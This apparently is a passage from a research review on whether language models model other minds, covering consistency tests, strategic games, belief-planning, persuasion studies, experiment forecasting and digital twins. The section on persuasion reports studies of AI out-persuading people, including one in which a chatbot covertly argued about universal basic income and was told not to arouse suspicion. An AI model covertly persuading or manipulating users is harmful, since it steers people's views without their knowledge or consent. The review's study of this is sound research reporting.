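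If GPT-4o had used one model of Jason's mind for both tasks, its corresponding answers should have closely matched.

| GPT-4o's answers about | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes, given what he did | 0.78 |
| What he likes, given what he did | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes, given what he did | 0.39 |

Only the answers about beliefs carried over well. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general model of how mental states produce behaviour.

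Part of the mismatch may come from the tasks. Waiting 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might expect Jason to cross a room for an apple but to settle for a film he doesn't much like rather than wait. Some of the questions also have no good answer. If Jason thinks the box beside him holds both fruits, nothing about his tastes explains why he would walk to the basket. Five of the nine combinations of beliefs that the researchers asked about have this problem, and a low correlation on those questions doesn't show much. These problems weaken the evidence from the figure of 0.18 for desires, but they don't fully account for it, because many of the other questions do have clear answers.

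The last experiment tested whether GPT-4o's explanations matched its own predictions within a single task. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he likes only one of the two fruits. A system predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he likes apples and 0.1 if he likes oranges, and it assigns equal probability to the two preferences. When told that he crossed the room, it should assign probability 0.9 to his liking apples, by the same calculation as for Ann and the tea. A system that answered 0.5 would not be using the same model to explain his action as it used to predict it.

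Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which requires only that the system would predict Jason's actual action from the beliefs or desires it infers. Both measures compare GPT-4o only with itself, so having an unusual theory of people would not count against it. GPT-4o was not fully consistent on either measure in either task. Muchovej and colleagues describe its predictions and explanations as unrelated, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong, because the two could be inconsistent in many cases and still be partly connected.

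They ran these tests in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from that May. They expected other language models to do similarly, but we can't tell from these results whether later models do. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as a false-belief experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Models gave the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. In every condition, GPT-5 gave nearly 100% to the container where she had left the object. GPT-4o gave that container 77% when the prompt revealed where the object now was, but only 43% when it didn't, although that information doesn't affect what the character believes. GPT-5 was far more consistent, but the experiment didn't require it to infer beliefs from actions or to transfer anything to a new subject.

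*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a related improvement in how models act on their own probability judgements. In the most capable models, a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct their behaviour across 16 prompts that called for different kinds of answer or decision. A model could be this coherent about its own beliefs and still represent another person's beliefs poorly.

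### Whether people would do better

People are inconsistent too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly has discussed experiments in which a director tells a participant which objects to pick up. The participant knows that the director can't see some of the objects, but often picks up one of those anyway. This is much like GPT-4o's mistake about the snake. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found in 2007 that adults also let what they know affect what they expect others to do. They used the kind of task that GPT-5 later answered almost perfectly.

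This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single inconsistency as proof that a model doesn't understand. It is less effective against SimpleToM, because Gu and colleagues gave people the same questions. Crowd workers answered 150 questions about 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less than the models' did between the question about awareness and the other two. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Gu and colleagues had already removed stories that people found unclear. They kept a story only if three other workers agreed on what the character would do if she knew the crucial fact and what she would do if she didn't. Still, the stories are two sentences long, and it would be strange for an adult to say that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will report it.

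The reply is stronger against Muchovej and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o with a set of rules that represents human judgement rather than with people's answers. People might also give different predictions about fruit and films, or explain Jason's choices in ways that don't fit their own predictions. Their answers would show how much consistency we can expect from someone who has a theory of mind. Mancoridis and Hitzig didn't compare models with people either, but with one another. A person rereading their own argument a week later might also fail to notice a missing step.

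## Experiments with games and persuasion

A model's answers to questions about Mary and her mouldy chips have no effect on what she does. In a competitive game, the model has to predict what its opponent will do and choose a move to suit. The opponent sees that move and may adapt to it, so a pattern that held for ten rounds can stop holding. Researchers can also program the opponent, and then they know exactly how it makes its choices.

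### Depth of reasoning

Players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about her opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, she might repeat her last move. A level-1 player assumes that his opponent is at level 0, so he plays whatever beats her last move. A level-2 player assumes that her opponent is at level 1. She expects him to play whatever beats her last move, and she plays whatever beats that.

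Suppose Ben is at level 1, and Ana wins the first round with rock against his scissors. What happens next depends on Ana's level. Each cell shows Ana's move, then Ben's.

| Round | Ana at level 0 | Ana at level 1 | Ana at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, scissors: wins | Rock, scissors: wins | Rock, scissors: wins |
| 2 | Rock, paper: loses | Rock, paper: loses | Scissors, paper: wins |
| 3 | Rock, paper: loses | Scissors, paper: wins | Paper, rock: wins |

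In round 2, Ben expects another rock and chooses paper. Ana, at level 2, foresees this and chooses scissors. In round 3, he expects scissors and chooses rock, so she chooses paper. She will keep winning as long as he stays at level 1.

Ana does best by reasoning exactly one level deeper than Ben, so she has to work out how deeply he reasons. She can lose by reasoning too deeply. If Ben were at level 0 and kept playing scissors, Ana at level 2 would draw the second round and lose the third.

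### People and models in two games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with people in two games of this kind. The researchers collected 2,099 runs from the models between August and October 2025, and tested 251 people. They told the people that their opponent was another person, though it was always a program.

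In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

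| Employee | Average earnings per round | When asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the prediction-first version of GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the others did worse. But people earned only slightly more than the 25 an employee would average by tossing a coin every round. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked on almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 on 95%, which made them easy for the employer to catch.

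Asking for a prediction raised the earnings of all three models given this prompt, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were at chance level, and Gemini's were worse. DeepSeek's gain must therefore have come mainly from becoming less predictable itself, since it worked on 40% of rounds instead of 1%.

The rock-paper-scissors game tested whether players could adjust to different opponents. People played 40 rounds against each of three programs, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Each run of GPT-5 or DeepSeek faced only one program. The letters J, Q and Z replaced the usual moves in these runs to discourage stock answers. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs, and its scores rose with the program's level. People's scores fell slightly as the level rose, and DeepSeek's fell about seven times as fast. Asking DeepSeek to predict before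 choosing a move halved its decline but didn't raise its overall score.

The comparison with people somewhat favours GPT-5, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. But DeepSeek had the same list and did much worse, so having the history was not enough to match GPT-5's performance.

### What formulas fitted to choices can show

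Sohail and colleagues also wanted to know how the players arrived at their choices. For the inspection game, they fitted four rival formulas:

- **Fixed rate:** The employee works at random with a constant probability.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The employee favours choices that have paid well and pays no attention to the employer.
- **Fictitious play:** The employee estimates from the employer's past choices how likely it is to inspect.
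- **Influence play:** The employee also allows for the effect of her own last choice on the employer.

In influence play, the employee updates her estimate *p* of the probability that the employer won't inspect:

new *p* = *p* + η(*E* − *p*) + κ(*W* − *w*)

*E* is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did. *W* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if she shirked, and *w* is her estimate of the probability the employer had given to her working. The numbers η and κ set how much weight she gives to the employer's choice and to her own. If κ is zero, the formula becomes fictitious play.

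Suppose *p* is 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employer inspects and finds the employee working, although she believes the employer thought there was only a 0.2 probability that she would work. Fictitious play lowers *p* to 0.35. Influence play then adds 0.08, giving 0.43, because an employer that has just seen her work has less reason to inspect next time. Her advantage from working rather than shirking is 50 − 100*p*, which is now 7 instead of the 15 that fictitious play gives.

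For each group of players, the researchers found the values of η and κ that best fitted the choices, then estimated how well each formula would predict new choices. Influence play was best for people, for GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they predicted first. Fictitious play was best for DeepSeek when it predicted first. With the ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning was best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no formula did better than a fixed rate for Gemini.

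The formula that wins such a comparison can still describe the player badly. When Sohail and colleagues simulated DeepSeek with its winning formula, the simulated player chose to work in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek did so in 1%. Simulations using influence play reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, they reproduced the work rate and earnings but switched in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself.

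A formula can fit a player's choices well without describing how the player made them. In influence play, the employee becomes more inclined to shirk after working and to work after shirking. A player who alternated out of habit would do the same without thinking about the employer, and none of the four formulas describes such a player. The fit shows that GPT-5's choices depended on its own past moves as well as the employer's, roughly as we would expect if it anticipated the employer's reaction. It doesn't show that GPT-5 represented what the employer expected.

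The rock-paper-scissors results give another reason for caution. The formula that best fitted DeepSeek's play with the ordinary prompt describes a player who keeps revising a belief about the opponent's level. The same formula best fitted people, who played much better. A sophisticated formula can therefore fit an unsuccessful player, so the fit alone doesn't show how well the player understands its opponent.

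### Winning without tracking beliefs

GPT-5 could beat a level-1 opponent by noticing that the opponent tends to play whatever beats GPT-5's recent moves. Like the behavioural rules that Povinelli and Vonk thought chimpanzees might follow, this wouldn't require any idea of what the opponent expects.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tried to separate winning from modelling the opponent. Their game was a form of hide-and-seek in which both players choose 0 or 1. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins otherwise. The opponents were programs that kept an explicit estimate of the language model's next move, so the researchers could check separately whether the model won, whether it predicted the opponent's move, and whether it correctly inferred the opponent's estimate.

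Even in such a simple game, a seeker with a more accurate estimate of the opponent's behavior can make a worse choice. Suppose the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.6. A seeker who estimates that probability at 0.45 makes the wrong choice, even though 0.45 is much closer to the truth than 0.95, which would lead to the right choice.

When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's expectation from recorded games, its estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50%. That guess was hard to beat because the opponents' expectations usually stayed fairly close to 50%. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the expectation as well as predict the move didn't reliably improve its predictions. But it could use the true expectations when the researchers supplied them. On 54 decisions, it chose the best move 67% of the time with its own estimates and 96% of the time with the true expectations.

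Similarly, GPT-4o's predictions about the mouldy chips improved greatly when it was reminded of what Mary knew. In hide-and-seek, though, using the supplied belief takes very little theory of mind. If a hider expects the seeker to choose 1, it will tend to choose 0, which a one-line rule can predict.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between play and reports after training a small Qwen model on past games. The model played better in both roles against a level-2 opponent, but its reports of the opponent's expectations were still worse than a constant guess. Better play is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more about its opponent's mind. The study didn't test people, who might also find it hard to put a number on what an opponent expects.

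### Bringing about a belief

Another way to test for a causal model is to start with a belief and ask for the events that would produce it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce particular beliefs by moving people between rooms and objects between containers. For example, to give Sally a false belief about where her chocolate is, a model could bring her into the room, put the chocolate in the basket, send her out and then move the chocolate to the box. Harder goals involved one person's belief about another's belief, or several beliefs that all had to hold at the end.

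Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with each person doing 15. The models also answered questions about finished stories in which the same goals had been met. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief and leaves out two small Claude models that failed nearly all of them.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
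| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models were about equally good at answering questions, but GPT-5 was far better at producing the beliefs and was the only model to beat people. On SimpleToM, by contrast, GPT-5 was much worse at predicting what Mary would do than at identifying what she knew, so the gap between recognizing a mental state and using that knowledge depends heavily on the task.

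Planning of this kind is better evidence of a causal model than answering a question about Sally, because the language model must work out which events will lead to the belief and in what order. But the characters went wherever the model sent them and did nothing else, and a rule such as "move the object only when the character is out of the room" would solve many of the tasks. The models' success rates also varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying partly on word associations rather than on one general ability. They don't claim that GPT-5 solved the tasks the way people do.

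### Persuasion

Persuasion is less direct evidence, because a persuader can succeed either by working out what a particular listener believes and cares about or by using arguments that work on most people.

AI systems are good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people try to change strangers' minds about UK policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted them by about 13. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Most of the effect on opinions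 wore off within months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount they wrote. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

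A persuader who can't tell which argument will persuade a particular listener can compensate by using many. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. They also mention that each claim might add a little, or that a long list might just look convincing. However, they had told the models to rely on information, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models could have persuaded people by working out which arguments would suit each listener.

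*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly in an earlier experiment with 76,977 people. Giving models information about the listener, such as the person's opinion and reasons for holding it, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling them to be persuasive. Two strategies that depend on the listener, moral reframing (presenting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals made AI more persuasive than a single generic message.

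These results suggest that modeling the listener contributed little to persuasion, but they don't show that the language models had no model of the listener. Personal details about the listener may have added little because the language models had already learned what they needed from the conversation, or because such details are a poor guide to which arguments will work.

A chatbot's weeks of familiarity with its users didn't make up for having little chance to argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. Many also gave it a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.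 Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, though a broader measure of opinion showed a slightly clearer change. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues had also told the chatbot not to arouse suspicion, so it couldn't have used a detailed understanding of someone to press the point. We can learn more from the experiment about the conditions for persuasion than about how well the chatbot understood its users.

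In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which success depends on what the listener knows and wants. A persuader knows how three policy proposals would affect three outcomes, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The listener knows only some of this and has his own priorities. Two particular facts would persuade him to choose the persuader's proposal, but if he hears everything, he will choose a different one. A persuader who doesn't know what the listener wants has to ask him, then decide which facts to leave out.

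In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and followed its assigned priorities exactly. In the second, the listeners were people. The persuaders were OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human volunteers.

| Listener | What the persuader knew | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The listener's knowledge and priorities | 65% | 22% |
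| Program | Neither | 6% | 29% |
| Person | Neither | 51% | 34% |

When the program's mental states were hidden, o3 did about as well as someone revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) had found the same weakness in o1-preview. The failure might come partly from poor planning over several turns or from the program's unhelpfulness as a partner, as well as from a poor grasp of the program's preferences.

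Yet o3 did well when people, rather than the program, played the listener. Its lead over human persuaders could be due to chance, since each group played fewer than 50 games that counted, but its success rate was far above what random disclosure would achieve. The human listeners may have told o3 what they cared about without being asked, so that it could use this information as GPT-5.4 used the beliefs that researchers supplied. Or they may have responded to confident arguments that didn't fit their assigned priorities. In either case, o3 could persuade people without being able to find out for itself what a listener knew and wanted, which it had failed to do with the program.

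## Forecasts of survey answers and experimental results

A health department choosing between two vaccination leaflets needs to know each leaflet's treatment effect, the difference it makes to people's average response. It doesn't need to know how any particular reader will react. OpenAI's o3 could persuade people without being able to find out what a listener wanted, and a forecaster might similarly predict averages well while knowing little about individuals. Researchers have compared language models' forecasts for both groups and individuals with large numbers of recorded answers.

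### Predicting treatment effects

In July 2026, *Nature* published a study of group forecasts by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues. They had collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a survey experiment, researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in three steps:

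1. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the material from one condition and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer.
2. They repeated this for a representative range of respondents and for each condition.
3. They compared the simulated answers across conditions to get the predicted effect.

Suppose GPT-4 simulates respondents who rate their willingness to be vaccinated out of 100. Those who read a leaflet average 68 and those who read nothing average 62, so the predicted effect of the leaflet is 6 points. If the real averages are 58 and 52, GPT-4 has overestimated willingness by 10 points in both conditions, but the predicted effect is still correct because the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. A model can therefore predict experimental effects accurately even when its forecasts of poll answers are poor.

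GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, which was as high as or higher than that of human forecasters. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, and some open-weight models also did well. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone, so GPT-4 and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes.

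GPT-4's training data might have included some of the experiments, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted before that data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the earlier version of the paper and remained high in the later one. GPT-4 therefore wasn't just repeating results from its training data. It may still have relied on similar experiments in that data, as a social scientist relies on earlier studies.

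A model can write fluently and still be poor at forecasting experimental results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, used two models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 experts. GPT-3.5 also writes fluent English, but its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07.

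### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive by a factor of about two. Suppose one leaflet raises willingness by 2 points and another by 4, and GPT-4 predicts 4 and 8. It correctly picks the better leaflet but doubles both effects. If it doubled every effect, the correlation between predicted and actual effects would still be 1, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation.

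This matters to anyone who uses the forecasts to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each of two groups:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Detecting a real effect of d = 0.1 requires about 1,600 people per group. If a model predicts d = 0.2, the formula gives only 400 per group, and a study of that size would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

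One possible reason for the exaggeration is that real participants skim the material, get distracted or already know what it says. A simulated respondent has the whole leaflet in its prompt and an instruction to respond to it. If inattention explains much of the error, GPT-4 may understand how the leaflet affects a careful reader but misjudge how carefully people read.

Researchers can use biased forecasts if they also collect some answers from people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study such methods as an alternative to replacing participants. In a simple version, if a model predicts an average of 70 for a large group, but its predictions average 8 points too high for the 200 members who answer, the corrected estimate is 62. The correction works whether or not the model understands anything about the people, so the usefulness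 of the corrected forecasts isn't evidence of understanding.

### Similar treatments and combined causes

GPT-4's predictions were less accurate for 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments with the same purpose at once, such as different messages encouraging people to exercise. A forecaster can do fairly well across 70 unrelated experiments by knowing that heavy-handed manipulations usually have larger effects than subtle ones. That knowledge probably helps less in choosing among a dozen similar messages. Experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so the task seems hard for people too.

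Models also have more trouble when two causes act together. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects (the average difference that one factor makes) but only 47% of the interactions, in which the difference one factor makes depends on another. For example, news that the tea has moved changes which cupboard Ann opens if she wants tea, but not if she wants coffee.

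Beliefs and desires interact in this way, so a forecaster with a good causal model of minds should be able to predict interactions. The low score is some evidence that GPT-4 relied on simpler generalisations about what each factor does on its own. But interactions are also harder to detect in the original experiments, and some published ones may be false, in which case GPT-4 was right not to predict them.

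### Twins made from interviews

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data on one real person and prompted to answer as that person would. Twins can be wrong about individuals even when their errors cancel out when averaged across people.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers put each interview transcript in a model's prompt and asked the model to answer the survey as the person interviewed.

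The first version of the study, from 2024, reported that the twins predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own. For instance, if people gave the same answer again 80% of the time and their twins matched them 68% of the time, the score would be 68/80, or 85%. A predictor can score fairly high on this scale without distinguishing between people. In the latest version's data, predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would match 59.3% of answers, compared with 79.5% for people repeating themselves, which gives a score of about 75%.

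### More than 500 answers per person

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on a wider range of questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, thinking skills and economic preferences. Answering took nearly two and a half hours on average. To create each twin, the team gave GPT-4.1 all of one person's answers. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job, and the twins answered the same questions as the participants.

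Peng and colleagues scored each prediction by how far it was from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people and their twins on each outcome. They compared the twins with GPT-4.1 given either no information about the person or only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party.

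| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved the correlation more clearly, but 0.2 is still low. It is about the same as the correlation between people's height and intelligence, and a forecast with that correlation accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

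It would help to know how accurately people could have repeated their own answers. In an earlier test with Twin-2K-500, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions twice. That implies people repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy. The earlier test used different questions, so 82% is only a rough guide to the best score a twin could have achieved on the new ones.

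The twins weren't very good at averages either. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a researcher could get a similarly accurate average by asking about ten people. This is compatible with GPT-4's success at predicting treatment effects, because an error that is the same in every condition makes each average wrong but cancels out when one is subtracted from another.

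### Who feels in control

One outcome in Peng and colleagues' study was people's ratings of how much they felt a lack of control. The correlation between GPT-4.1's predictions and these ratings was 0.105 when the model had only demographic facts, and 0.555 when it had all their earlier answers. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907, so the predictions were still about as far from people's ratings, but GPT-4.1 was much better at identifying who felt less in control than others.

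A model that can rank people by how strongly they feel something has some information about their mental states, even if it can't predict which number they will circle. People use rating scales differently, so someone could know her friend well without knowing whether he would rate his anxiety a 4 or a 5. Judging the twins by accuracy alone would therefore underrate them here. But Peng and colleagues chose this outcome because the contrast between accuracy and correlation was unusually sharp, and its correlation is far above the average. The twins' prompts also included answers to 279 personality questions, which may have covered much the same feelings.

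### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five systematic ways in which the twins differed from people.

| Distortion | What they found |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with only demographic facts than to the real person's |
| Uneven accuracy across groups | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious habits |
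| Ideological bias | Twins had more trust in other people and were more accepting of algorithms that make hiring decisions |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew more than people and avoided some common errors of judgement |

A narrow spread of answers can minimise forecasting error. Suppose half of a group will answer 1 and half will answer 5, and a forecaster can't tell who is who. If large errors count more heavily than small ones, her best forecast is 3 for everyone, even though nobody will give that answer. When forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, squared error is smallest if the forecasts have a fifth of the real answers' spread. A simulation meant to resemble a population needs the full spread, so a twin can't be ideal both for that and for predicting individual answers. The same reasoning weakens the evidence for stereotyping, since a careful forecaster who learned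 little from the 500 answers would also stay close to her demographic guess.

The errors about knowledge are harder to explain as sensible caution. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to get them all right, unlike their human counterparts. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error about Baltimore residents when it greatly underestimated how many knew nothing about Homeland.

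The twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option after someone adds a clearly worse version of it. They showed a strong default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins were repeating what they had learned about the classic experiment from their training text. A person who understood why people stick with defaults should expect the effect in both experiments.

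This is a reason for caution about GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments. The results couldn't have been in its training text, but the ideas that many of the experiments tested may have been. Experiments whose designs have no close precedent in the literature would be the most informative.

### Richer information and a newer model

Park and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. They also compared the interviews with other kinds of information. They removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so that a twin couldn't copy its answer from the interview.

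| Information about the person | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| None, using the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the interview and the survey answers, Opus 5.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's consistency in their own answers. With demographic facts, it closed only a twentieth. The twins also matched the real person's answers more often than they matched the answers Opus 5.5 gave without personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues found the opposite.

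On questions with ranked options, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64, far above the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found. The newer model might explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Peng and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, but they did try GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. The best average correlation for GPT-4.1 was 0.23, after they turned off the randomness in its answers.

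A more likely explanation is that the two studies asked about different things. The General Social Survey asks mainly about settled parts of a person's life, such as religion, work and politics. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, Opus 5.5 can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. That takes knowledge of how people's lives usually go, but not a model of what she believes or wants. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions asked for reactions to new material, and those reactions would be harder to look up or deduce from the facts of someone's life.

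The extra information didn't help with five economic games, in which participants decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from people's by 0.27 when the twins had only demographic facts and by 0.29 when they had all the information. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so a better forecaster could have reduced the error, but not by much.

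What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do with money. A model that learns about people from their own accounts would then capture how they describe themselves better than why they act. Park and colleagues suggest that records of people's behavior might help.

Three of the researchers, including Park, later founded a company that develops simulations of people, and another holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

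### How people's answers fit together

To check whether a questionnaire measures what it should, psychologists look partly at how answers to different questions relate to one another. Park and colleagues applied similar tests to the twins.

| | Twins with demographic facts | Twins with interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
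| Share of variation that one underlying dimension can explain | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The twins' opinions on different questions were more strongly correlated than real people's, so a psychologist who studied twins instead of people would find a simpler structure of attitudes than people have. Richer information reduced each of these errors by about 60% but didn't remove them. The weak correlations among real answers may also help explain why Kumagae and Kaneko found that answers drawn independently resembled people's answers more than simulated respondents' answers did.

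The same study shows that models can exaggerate treatment effects by much more than a factor of two. Across five published experiments, twins with demographic facts overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those with interviews and surveys by 4.9. Part of the overestimate arises because researchers measure an effect by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of the answers. If the simulated answers have only 70% of the real spread, a correct difference will look 1.4 times too large. The rest of the error must come from the differences themselves. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic twins showed a positive effect and the twins with only survey answers showed a negative one.

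The predicted and real effects still had a correlation of 0.92 when the twins had the richest information. But this is based on five experiments, so it is weak evidence of how well the twins would predict other experiments.

### Training on people's answers

Further training can change how a model uses the information about people in its prompt. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from SocSci210, a dataset they assembled of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies it was not trained on, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely after this training. This is evidence that the model did more than memorise results, but a model could better match the distribution of a group's answers without getting better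 at telling its members apart.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' answers to the survey questions and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in its prompt, the model matched 69% of people's answers before training and 75.2% afterwards. With only demographic facts, it matched 62.2% after training, so it needed detailed information about the person to do well.

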